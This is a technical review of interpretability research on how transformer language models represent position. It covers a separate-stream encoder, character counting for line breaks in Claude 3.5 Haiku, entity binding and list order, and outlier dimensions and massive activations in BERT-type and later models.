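The streams still influence each other through attention. Each head computes one set of attention weights with the softmax and applies it to separate value vectors for meaning and position. Suppose two tokens have position values of 1 and 3. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first and 20% to the second because of their meanings, its position output is 1.4. With the percentages reversed, it is 2.6. The position stream can therefore depend on the words even though no word vector enters it.

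The feed-forward network connects the streams directly. It computes 3,072 intermediate values from all 768 numbers, then uses 192 of them to update the position vector and the other 2,880 to update the meaning vector. Each intermediate value is the product of two functions of the input, so it can combine information about a word and its position. For example, if one factor is large only for full stops and the other grows with position, their product indicates where a sentence ended.

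Finally, the model predicts missing words from the meaning vector alone. The position stream can help only by influencing the meaning stream in earlier steps.

### Training and comparison models

The design is based on *NeoBERT* (2025), an encoder with 250 million parameters that reads up to 4,096 tokens. Lequeu and colleagues trained a smaller version, with six layers, six heads per layer and a limit of 512 tokens, for 70,000 steps on about 22 billion tokens of English web text.

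During training, each text starts at a random place in the position table. A text of 100 tokens can start at any of 413 positions, but one of 512 tokens always starts at the first. Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *SHAPE* to make models rely less on absolute position. They trained translation models on sequences of ten joined sentences, then moved the first sentence to the end. The BLEU score for that sentence's translation fell 8.07 points with ordinary position vectors but only 1.45 with shifted ones. By discouraging the use of exact position numbers, random shifts may affect what the position stream learns.

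For comparison, Lequeu and colleagues trained three ordinary encoders on the same data, each with hidden states of 720 numbers. One adds learned position vectors to the input, one uses only a distance bias, and one uses rotary encoding. All four models did about equally well on standard benchmarks, except that the distance-bias model was weaker on two of them:

| Benchmark | Learned positions | Distance bias | Rotary | Separate streams |
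|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, language understanding | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MTEB, text embeddings | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| MTEB, sentence similarity only | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| SQuAD, question answering (F1) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The sentence-similarity score is the most relevant to whether the geometry of the vectors reflects meaning, because it measures how well the similarity of two sentences' vectors agrees with human ratings. The model with separate streams scored slightly lower than the models with learned positions or rotary encoding, so moving position into its own stream did not by itself make distances between vectors a better guide to meaning.

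### A position table with two main dimensions

The first two principal components account for 94.1% of the variance in the separate-stream model's position table, compared with 23.4% in the ordinary model with learned positions. The separate-stream table is narrower, with 48 columns instead of 720, but this explains little of the difference. In a random table with 512 rows and 48 columns, the first two components would account for only about 7% of the variance.

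Both components also change slowly with position. Waves that complete no more than two cycles over the 512 positions account for more than 98% of the variation in each. The ordinary model's main components vary quickly from one position to the next, and these slow waves account for less than 0.2% of their variation, less than they would in a random sequence.

A plausible reason for the difference is that the separate-stream model also has a distance bias. A head can use the bias to identify nearby tokens, so the position table only has to represent rough location. The ordinary model has to get both kinds of information from its position vectors. Lequeu and colleagues also think position can be this simple when a model has relative distances too. But they did not train an ordinary model with both position vectors and a distance bias, so we cannot tell how much of the simplicity comes from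 separating the streams.

### What the attention heads use

To find out what each of the 36 heads depends on, Lequeu and colleagues removed the meaning score, the position score or the distance bias and recomputed the softmax. They measured how much the attention weights changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the weights stay the same and grows as they differ more. They averaged the results over 500 Wikipedia texts.

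Nine heads specialise in matching meanings, and the other 27 depend strongly on the position stream. The distance bias seems to support the meaning heads, and no head relies mainly on it. In two heads of the last layer, for example, the meaning score favours similar tokens and the bias stops a token from attending to itself, so attention goes to similar words elsewhere in the text.

The division between heads is fairly clear, but the measurements show only proportions, because Lequeu and colleagues rescaled the three changes for each head. A head that changes little whatever is removed can therefore look the same as one that changes a lot. "Position" is a doubtful label for what the 27 heads use, because after the first layer the position stream also contains information about the text.

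### From positions to sentences

In plots of the position stream, tokens from the same sentence cluster together, and the clusters move further apart in deeper layers. The attention scores computed from this stream divide the text into blocks that correspond to sentences and paragraphs. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that the model gradually turns raw position into a representation of document structure.

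Sentences end at different positions in different texts, so the information about where they end has to come from tokens such as full stops and line breaks, which are in the meaning stream. Lequeu and colleagues confirmed that this link between the streams matters by training a version with a separate feed-forward network for each stream, in which the sentence blocks and clusters did not appear. The streams in this version still shared attention weights, but that indirect connection was apparently not enough to produce the blocks and clusters.

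The model therefore learns document structure only when the streams for meaning and position are not fully separate. Lequeu and colleagues give no numbers for the fully separate version, so it is unclear whether that version was also worse at predicting words.

They also tested for structure by training linear probes on 400 texts of 512 tokens and testing them on 100 others. From the position stream, the probes predicted each token's sentence number, counted from the start of the text, with an R² of 0.94 after the first layer and 0.85 after the fifth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sentence number rises steadily with position, so a plain position code would also score well. The scores also fall with depth, while the plots show sentences becoming more distinct.

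High scores for absolute position are equally ambiguous. In a text of 20 equally long sentences, the sentence number alone would predict a token's position with an R² of 0.9975. The probes therefore cannot distinguish a steady position code from one that jumps at each sentence boundary. A better test would be to predict whether a sentence boundary lies between two tokens a fixed distance apart. Without such a test, the evidence for sentence coding consists mainly of plots of individual texts.

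### Position in the meaning stream

The probes for absolute position give these R² values after each layer:

| Hidden states | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Distance bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Learned positions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Separate streams, both | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | Not tested |
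| Position stream only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | Not tested |
| Meaning stream only | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The separate-stream model keeps most of its position information in the position stream, but some is also in the meaning stream. Predicting a token's position from the meaning stream with an R² of 0.44 gives a typical error of about 111 positions, compared with 148 for always guessing the middle of the text and 15 for an R² of 0.99. So the meaning stream indicates roughly which part of a text a token comes from, but not its exact position.

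This information could have come from a source other than the position stream. The distance-bias model has no position vectors, but from the second layer on, its hidden states contain more information about absolute position than the meaning stream does. One possible source is the edges of the text. A token near the beginning has few tokens before it and many after it, and a distance bias lets attention respond to that difference. The meaning stream has the same kind of bias, so some information about absolute position might remain even if the position stream were deleted.

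The result is much clearer for a token's relative position in its sentence, measured from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last. Probes on the position stream scored between 0.04 and 0.06 in every layer tested. Probes on the meaning stream scored 0.42 after the first layer, 0.73 to 0.76 after the next four, and 0.58 after the last. Adding the position stream improved the score by at most 0.01.

The position stream's failure is not surprising, because its main components change slowly over the whole text, while progress through a sentence returns to zero at every boundary, and the boundaries differ between texts. It is more informative that the meaning stream contains so much of this local position information. All three ordinary models also contain a lot of it, with scores of 0.67 to 0.80 in the second to fourth layers.

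Some of the probe's score may come from the words themselves. The last token of a sentence is often a full stop, so a probe could learn to output 1 whenever it detects a full stop. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check for such shortcuts, in which researchers also train the probe on a control task and measure how much better it does on the real task. But word identity cannot easily explain why the score rises from 0.42 to 0.73 between the first and second layers. The model is probably combining each word with information about its neighbours.

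The meaning stream has to represent local word order because the model has to fill in missing words. In "the dog bit the ___", the right word depends on what comes before and after the gap. The design separates a token's rough location in the text from most other information but leaves word order mixed with meaning.

### Why position disappears from the last layer

In the ordinary model with learned positions, the R² for absolute position falls from 0.82 after the fifth layer to 0.24 after the sixth. (The paper's text gives 0.34 instead of 0.24.) Lequeu and colleagues suspected that training for word prediction caused the drop, because the model makes its predictions from the whole final hidden state.

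They tested this by training a second separate-stream model that predicted missing words from all 768 numbers instead of only the 720 in the meaning stream. The two models had similar probe scores through the fifth layer. After the sixth, the second model's position stream had lost much of its position information, but the original's had not.

Because the models differed only in what the prediction step could use, this is good evidence that word prediction removes position information from the last layer. It is less clear that the original model actively preserves position. Its final position vector has no effect on the predictions, so training never adjusts the weights that produce the last update to that vector. Position information probably remains because the running sum carries it forward and the untrained update changes it little.

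Other models also lose information about position in their later layers. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found that probes could recover position almost perfectly from the lowest three layers of BERT-type models, but that much of this information gradually disappeared in higher layers. Haviv and colleagues found a significant loss in the final layers of all the causal models they probed.

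Something other than training to predict words could also cause the loss of position information. *P-Transformer* (2022) probed for position in six-layer translation encoders, whose output goes to a separate decoder. Accuracy was very high in the first three layers and then declined. The final output of the encoder for whole documents contained almost no absolute position information. A broader explanation would be that the upper layers drop whatever the next stage of the model doesn't need. This would also explain the gradual loss before the last layer in the model with learned positions.

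### Whether the extra stream improves the representation

Lequeu and colleagues next asked whether keeping position makes the hidden states more informative about language. They used Flash-Holmes, a set of probes for 65 linguistic phenomena. Since the separate-stream model has about 6% more parameters than the three main comparison models, they added a rotary model with 768 dimensions for a fairer comparison. The table gives the average scores by field:

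| Field | Rotary, 720 | Rotary, 768 | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Syntax | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Semantics | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Discourse | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Reasoning | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The separate-stream model scored best on 42 of the 65 phenomena, including 12 ties. The paper's abstract gives 49, which matches the count, including ties, against only the three main comparison models. The count of 42 seems to include the comparison with the wider rotary model as well.

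Most of the gains are small. Widening the rotary model lowered its semantics score by 0.02, which suggests that differences of this size may not mean much. The published results also probably contain an error, because the models with learned positions and with a distance bias have identical scores on all 65 phenomena. Two models that differ so much on the position probes are unlikely to match exactly here, so at least one set of scores is unreliable.

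A few differences are too large to dismiss as noise. The separate-stream model improved most on sentence order, scoring 0.89 against 0.72 for the best of the main comparison models. It also did better at identifying the top-level phrases of a sentence (0.47 against 0.37) and parts of speech (0.71 against 0.63). But it did worse on the gender of a sentence's subject (0.57 against 0.75 for the rotary model) and grammatical case (0.72 against 0.89).

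Lequeu and colleagues attribute the gains to the structural information that the position stream preserves. This fits the sentence-order result, but such a gain may only mean that a probe can recover position from the extra 48 numbers, not that the meaning vectors improved. Probing the meaning stream alone would help settle this. In a related test, linear regressions predicted the meaning stream about equally well from the hidden states of each ordinary model, so separating position does not seem to have produced a very different representation of meaning.

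### Longer texts, larger models and decoders

The experiments cover one small design and texts of at most 512 tokens. A position stream that mainly represents rough location and document structure should be most useful in long documents, but these models cannot process them. Lequeu and colleagues have not tested whether the two-dimensional table and the specialised heads would appear in a model with billions of parameters.

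Most large language models are decoders with a causal mask, which would make the streams harder to keep separate. Ruscio and colleagues point out that the mask makes attention weights depend on absolute position. In a separate-stream decoder, those weights would also act on the meaning vectors, so position could enter the meaning stream even if each stream had its own feed-forward network.

This matters for one use that Lequeu and colleagues propose, in which a decoder with separate streams would store a document's meaning vectors once and reuse them wherever the document appears in a prompt. Information about progress through a sentence would stay correct when the document moves, but traces of absolute position would become wrong, and even the encoder's meaning stream contains some.

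## Positions that a model works out from the text

In the encoder with separate streams, the position vectors came to indicate which sentence a token belonged to, information that a position table alone cannot supply. Large language models also track other positions, such as the number of characters so far in a line or which person was named third in a text. They have to compute these positions from the words, so it is less clear what separating position from meaning would involve.

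### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Court rulings, old emails and many other texts have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line will break, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the maximum width and the length of the next word. A token's index gives none of these numbers, because tokens vary in length.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) works out where lines should break. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, with maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

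After an early layer, a linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. But when the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six directions accounted for 95% of their variance. In the first three directions, the curve looks like a helix. GPT-2's position table has a similar shape, but each of its points represents a token's place in the whole text.

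Like GPT-2's helix, the curve may have the advantage of keeping the 150 counts apart without very long vectors. Layer normalisation would mostly remove the extra length. But six dimensions are too few to make all the distant counts perpendicular. Cosine similarity is high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts somewhat further apart, and positive again beyond that. A higher cosine similarity therefore doesn't always mean that two counts are numerically closer.

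The model computes the number of characters so far in a line from information about words. Its static embeddings encode how many characters each token has. Several heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Together, five of these heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

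The model represents the line width at the line-break tokens, and other heads compare it with the count. In the 2026 version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues report that the probe directions for count and width are poorly aligned in the hidden state, with a cosine of at most about 0.25 (an angle of at least about 76 degrees). But after one head applies its query and key matrices, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

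That head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Several heads each respond most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and their combined output gives a more precise estimate of how many characters remain. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in near-orthogonal subspaces, so a plane can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this plane ranked a place with a line break above one without a break about 91% of the time.

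### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve's main directions from an early layer. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. As a baseline, they also deleted random subspaces of the same size.

The researchers also changed the count directly. In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line holds 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more including its space and full stop, so the model correctly predicts a line break. At the last two tokens and in three early layers, they subtracted the average hidden state for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. This could change whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the edit to the six main directions.

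The averages contain some information about words. The count includes the current token, so low counts go with short tokens. For example, only tokens of at most three characters can have a count of 3. This information is unlikely to explain the whole result, because ablating the subspace did little harm to the prediction of ordinary words.

Another experiment shows that the count depends on more than the length of the tokens. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where a model might need to restart its count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@". This disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and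 those with the largest effects were mostly symbols used in code.

### The order of items in a list

Models also track order when they have to link items to their attributes. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model marks an item and its attribute with matching vectors. These vectors seem to occupy a continuous subspace, in which the model confuses nearby vectors but distinguishes distant ones.

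Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in models' hidden states that encodes the order in which a text lists things. They gave Llama 2 and other models lists of the contents of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of the box named in the unfinished sentence. In the middle layers, these states lay in order along one direction, from the first box in the list to the last.

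Moving the hidden state of the first box along this direction changed the model's answer. In one example, the listed attributes were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Steps of increasing size made Llama 2 answer stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. Five of the six answers were the intended ones. The third should have been coat, the item after map.

The direction could have encoded the index of a token instead of the order of the items, since later items also have higher indices. Dai and colleagues checked this by adding introductions of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", which shift every index but leave the order unchanged. The value along the direction correlated highly with the order of the boxes and almost not at all with the length of the introduction. The direction was still visible in another test, where they repeated a fixed sentence so that boxes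 with different places in the order had the same index.

In longer passages, a model may need to track two kinds of order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts about several people that gave several facts about each, such as birthplace and current home. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the hidden states of the answers formed a rough grid, with the people in order along one direction and the relations in order along the other. Moving a hidden state across the grid changed which answer the model was most likely to give. Disturbing the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while equivalent changes in random directions had little or no effect.

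The grid also reflects meaning. When a text said that someone "works as" a coach, "serves as" an editor, "hates being" a guard and "dislikes being" a student, coach and editor had similar vectors in the grid's subspace, and so did guard and student. The boundary between these groups moved when the researchers changed which relations had similar meanings, so the vectors were not similar only because the items were neighbours. Projections fitted to texts on one subject also predicted order less well in texts on other subjects. These directions are useful for controlling order, but they also encode other information.

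### Finding an item by position or by content

A model can answer a question about a list without using order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) distinguish three ways of finding an item. The model can look for the group at a certain place in the list (positional), look for the group that contains the word in the question (lexical), or use a pointer to the answer itself (reflexive). Models need the reflexive way because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the mask keeps "tea" out of the hidden state of "Tim", so a model asked who loves tea cannot find Tim by looking for a name whose hidden state contains "tea".

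To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two prompts and copied the final token's hidden state from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieved the answer. The first prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The answer to the first prompt then depends on what the copied hidden state contains:

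| Information the model uses | Answer |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | Jam |
| The word in the question: "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer: "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing from the copied state | Tea |

The researchers found all three in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on position for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, position alone determined only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The position signal is less precise there, and the other two help the model pick out the right item.

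A formula that combines all three closely matched the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B gave to the possible answers. The average similarity was 0.95, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only one exact position scored 0.44, and giving all groups equal probability scored 0.50. The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 makes position seem less important than it is, because a formula with only a blurred position signal scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which part of the group the question asked for.

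The way a model encodes position also affects which kind of answer it gives. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the test on 22 models. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in all 13 models that use standard rotary encoding in every layer, and at most 0.53 in the nine models whose position encoding varies between layers. These two limits are close, and the groups overlap on some individual tasks. The models also differ in training data and size.

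A comparison of three 665-million-parameter models is more informative because they had the same training settings. One attends to the whole text in every layer. In the other two, half the layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and one of these models uses rotary encoding only in those layers. Enouen and Galhotra also trained linear probes to predict a box's place in a list of 20 and the object in the box:

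| Model | Positional ratio | Order probe | Object probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, rotary encoding | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Half windowed, rotary encoding everywhere | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Half windowed, rotary encoding only in windows | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Removing rotary encoding from the layers that see the whole text therefore made the model rely less on position. It also made order harder for a probe to identify, while the object remained easy to identify. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the weaker order signal made the model rely more on content. This is plausible, but the probe still identified order with 82.7% accuracy, far above the 5% expected by chance, so the model retained a lot of information about order.

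When the same model had to return every value for a key in a long text, it scored 80.8%, against 35.0% for the first model. But it was worse at choosing between similar keys. With four keys that shared two of their four words, its accuracy was 57.4%, against 84.6% for the first model. The shift from position to content may explain part of this loss, but it cannot be the only factor, because the windowed model with rotary encoding everywhere also did worse, at 75.4%, without relying less on position.

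### Letters and places in multiple-choice questions

In most multiple-choice questions, the first option is labelled A and the second B, so a direction that separates the options could represent their order, their letters or both. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B by reordering the letters while leaving the options in place, so that the first option might be labelled C.

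Wong and colleagues used questions about the colour of an object and plotted the first two principal components of the hidden states at the option letters. With the usual letters, the hidden states clustered by option. When they permuted the letters, the layout changed substantially in Qwen3-8B but still mostly followed the order of the options in Llama-3.2-3B. They suggest that Qwen3-8B entangles an option's position with the alphabetical order of the letters.

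The plots support this only weakly, and the researchers do not quantify the change. Permuting the letters makes letter and place vary separately, so the main components could change even if the model stored the two at right angles. Suppose place runs along one axis and letter along another. The four options lie on a diagonal with the usual labels, so a single component describes them, but they spread over the plane when the labels are permuted. A better test would use the permuted prompts to estimate separate directions for letter and place, then measure how much those directions overlap.

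In both models, place and letter are easier to tell apart later in the prompt. Wong and colleagues trained probes on ordinary science questions to predict which of the four options was correct, then tested them on questions with permuted letters. Just after the last option, middle-layer probes identified the correct option's place but not its letter. Near the answer, late-layer probes identified its letter but not its place. The models seem to choose an option by its place or content, then find its letter.

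The place signal after the last option may not control the answer directly. Replacing the part of the hidden state that the probe reads with the corresponding part from another prompt hardly changed the answer. The same edit at the opening bracket just before the answer had a large effect. One possible explanation is that the model can recover the choice from other tokens, such as those of the options.

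### Why averages at a fixed index miss these positions

Song and Zhong compute each position mean by averaging over many texts at the same index, which would erase most of the signals in these experiments. Suppose a model represents progress through a line as a point on a circle, and the lines in text B are always half a line out of step with those in text A. At every index, the two texts have opposite points, so their average is the centre of the circle. Each text's average over complete lines is also the centre. The position means and context means are therefore both zero, and all of the signal goes into the interaction remainder.

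With real texts, the position means might pick up part of the character count at the beginning, if every text starts a new line there. Later line breaks would soon come at different indices in different texts, so averaging would blur the count. The order of the boxes would be lost even more completely. In Dai and colleagues' prompts, the question comes at about the same index whichever box it names, so averaging at that index combines all seven places in the list.

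A model can therefore have a well-organised position code even when the remainder is large. Researchers can find the code by averaging hidden states grouped by character count or list order instead of index, but they have to know which quantity to group by. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes and interventions at first because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line's width. They identified the right quantities only after breaking the hidden states into interpretable features.

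Changing a candidate subspace is a better test of it than measuring how much variance it explains. For both character count and list order, moving a hidden state to another value changed the model's answer as expected. It helps to test on new words, so that the edit cannot depend on particular names. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) calculates the average vectors for the first and second pair from half of the names and tests swapping them on the other half.

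An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found a helix for the character count in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model to make this helix more regular, without training it on line breaks, and its average error in placing a break fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But copying only the improved geometry into the original model did not reproduce the gain.

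The same happened in a task with questions such as which month comes four months after June. Training the geometry raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the new values in the targeted directions raised it only to 37.3%, and copying random directions had a similarly small effect. Copying the 16 most changed directions recovered most of the improvement. Training on one subspace had evidently changed other parts of the hidden state that the model needed, so the failed edit does not show that the original subspace was irrelevant.

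## Removing position from BERT vectors and image features to read meaning

People often treat embeddings that are close together as similar in meaning. Search engines do this to rank documents, and linguists do it to compare the senses of a word. Removing position information should make the distance between embeddings a better guide to meaning, and researchers have tried this with BERT-type models and vision models.

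### The entries that dominate BERT's vectors

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran film reviews and Quora questions through BERT and RoBERTa and collected more than three million hidden-state vectors from each model. In 96.6% of BERT's vectors, the 557th of the 768 entries was the smallest. In RoBERTa, the 588th entry was the largest in every vector, and the 77th was the smallest in 88%. Researchers call such entries outlier dimensions.

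A single outlier among 768 entries can inflate cosine similarity. If that entry is always 28 and the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two vectors have an average cosine of about 0.51. Without the outlier, the average would be zero.

To measure anisotropy, Luo and colleagues compared random words from 1,000 pairs of sentences. In RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity was above 0.5 in nearly all layers. Setting the one or two outlier entries to zero, which they call clipping, brought the average close to zero in both models, so most of the anisotropy came from those entries.

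The researchers traced these outliers to position. The 557th entry is also the smallest in BERT's first position embedding, but it does not stand out in the other position embeddings or in the static embeddings. Layer normalisation could spread the outlier to every token, because the learned scale and shift are the same at all positions. In RoBERTa, the 588th entry is the largest in 99.8% of the position embeddings from the fourth onwards.

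A vector entry with the same value for every token carries no information about position. In Song and Zhong's four-part split, it would belong to the overall average and add nothing to the position means. Clipping it would therefore remove something all tokens share rather than position. BERT's outlier is not exactly constant, though, so its small variations could still carry position information.

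Luo and colleagues tested this with linear probes that predicted a token's position. They multiplied each entry by its weight in the probe and found that the outliers contributed strongly. This measure favours large entries even if they hardly vary. The probes also had no intercept, the constant that a linear model normally adds to its prediction, so a large, nearly constant entry can serve as one. For example, short sentences make early positions more common, so a probe can guess better by using the outlier to add a fixed amount to the scores of those positions. A better test would shuffle the outlier's values among tokens and measure how much accuracy the probe loses.

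### Word senses and sentence similarity

Clipping should help most in tasks that rely directly on cosine similarity. Luo and colleagues tested it on 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word, where the task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both. They predicted the same sense if the cosine between the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Clipping raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa.

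Each gain amounts to about 49 more correct pairs, and some of it may come from the choice of thresholds. The researchers tried only nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and picked the best layer and threshold on the same pairs they used to measure accuracy. Before clipping, RoBERTa did best at 0.9, the highest threshold they tried. Since its similarities were bunched near the top, a finer choice such as 0.93 might have given the same gain without clipping.

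The improvement was larger for whole sentences. The researchers averaged the token vectors in each sentence and compared the cosines between these averages with human ratings of the sentences' similarity. The table gives the rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for the best layer in each case. GloVe, the method from 2014, is the baseline.

| Test set | GloVe | BERT | BERT, clipped | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, clipped |
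|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 58.02 | 58.61 | 63.06 | 56.60 | 60.61 |
| SICK-R | 53.76 | 60.78 | 61.74 | 64.68 | 64.82 |
| STS 2012 | 55.14 | 48.00 | 50.40 | 40.00 | 43.44 |
| STS 2013 | 70.66 | 61.19 | 61.44 | 58.33 | 59.72 |
| STS 2014 | 59.73 | 50.10 | 54.52 | 49.79 | 51.92 |
| STS 2015 | 68.25 | 61.15 | 67.00 | 64.39 | 66.15 |
| STS 2016 | 63.66 | 62.38 | 64.18 | 64.82 | 67.14 |

Clipping improved every result, but GloVe still did better on the sets from 2012 to 2015, so the outliers were only part of the problem. In a smaller, distilled version of BERT, though, clipping lowered the correlation on five of the seven sets.

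Luo and colleagues also measure self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences, and subtract the average cosine between random words. The result rose after clipping, which is easy to misread because some rise would follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose a constant outlier makes up half of each vector's squared length, and the remaining parts have an average cosine of 0.6 for the same word and 0 for random words. Before clipping, the word's self-similarity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, and subtracting the baseline of 0.5 leaves 0.3. After clipping, the result is 0.6, although the rest of each vector has not changed.

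Clipping changed the accuracy of classifiers trained on the vectors by at most half a percentage point on three sets of reviews. Unlike cosine similarity, a trained classifier can give an outlier little weight.

### Position or word frequency

Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position embeddings and one without, to test whether position embeddings cause the outliers. In the model with position embeddings, the same entry was the largest in 82.56% of vectors. The model without them had no outliers, which seems to support Luo and colleagues' account.

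However, the second model had a perplexity of 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the first. Like Haviv and colleagues' BERT-type model without position information, it predicted text very badly. Outliers might appear in any model that learns to predict text well. A fairer comparison would use an encoder with a distance bias or rotary encoding, which can learn word order without position embeddings.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, give a rival explanation based on token frequency. They studied the same two entries in RoBERTa and two others in a version of BERT. The size of these entries in a token's hidden state correlated with the token's frequency in the training data, much more strongly than the size of random entries did. The correlation remained when they left out the special tokens that mark the start and end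 of BERT's input.

BERT also relies on the outliers while it runs. Puccetti and colleagues disabled its two outliers in every layer by setting just 48 parameters, out of 110 million, to zero. Accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions had no effect. Without the outliers, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often. It also stopped concentrating attention on special tokens and punctuation in the layer the researchers plotted. Clipping the outliers from a finished vector to compare distances avoids these effects because the model has already run.

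Puccetti and colleagues then trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. They measured how much MNLI accuracy fell when they disabled each model's most damaging outlier:

| Training text | Accuracy | Loss without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| An end marker after each sentence | 79.6% | 12.7 points |
| An end marker every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 31.8 points |
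| As in the first row, with many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 2.4 points |

The third model supports the frequency account, because its outliers were much less important. But replacing words at random also damages the text's meaning and grammar, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the outliers may have mattered less partly because the model was worse. The second model fits the account less well, because its outlier became more important even though its text had about a tenth as many end markers. The researchers suggest the model depended more on this outlier because it had only one.

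All three models had position embeddings, so the experiment cannot show that outliers would form without them. Frequency and position are also hard to separate in BERT because its start marker is both very common and always first. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that "both mechanisms may play a role", and neither paper's evidence supports a stronger conclusion.

### Extreme values in later models

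Later language models also have entries with extreme values, but usually at only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that these extreme values occur in two fixed entries in Llama 2 7B, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They can be 100,000 times larger than other values and stay nearly constant whatever the input. They cannot come from a position table, because Llama 2 uses rotary encoding instead of one.

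Extreme values can arise in models that don't add position vectors to their embeddings, such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, though position can still determine where they appear. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Llama 2 develops them at the first position in the text, whereas Mistral-7B does so only if there is a start marker there, and otherwise develops them at the first full stop. This doesn't settle what happens in BERT, where extreme values affect nearly every token.

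Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks of a model create the massive activations, mainly through their feed-forward networks, and a few late blocks cancel them. Distances in the middle layers are therefore the most exposed to distortion, particularly if they involve the first token. The researchers suppressed the massive activations by changing the model's normalisation, without making the model worse at predicting text. This suggests that the extreme values are a side effect of the design rather than something language models need.

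*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, each trained with a different random seed. The three largest entries were different in each model, so a list of entries to clip in one model may be useless in another. In a smaller model, the peak size of the massive activation also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The peak was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the weight decay would roughly halve the peak.

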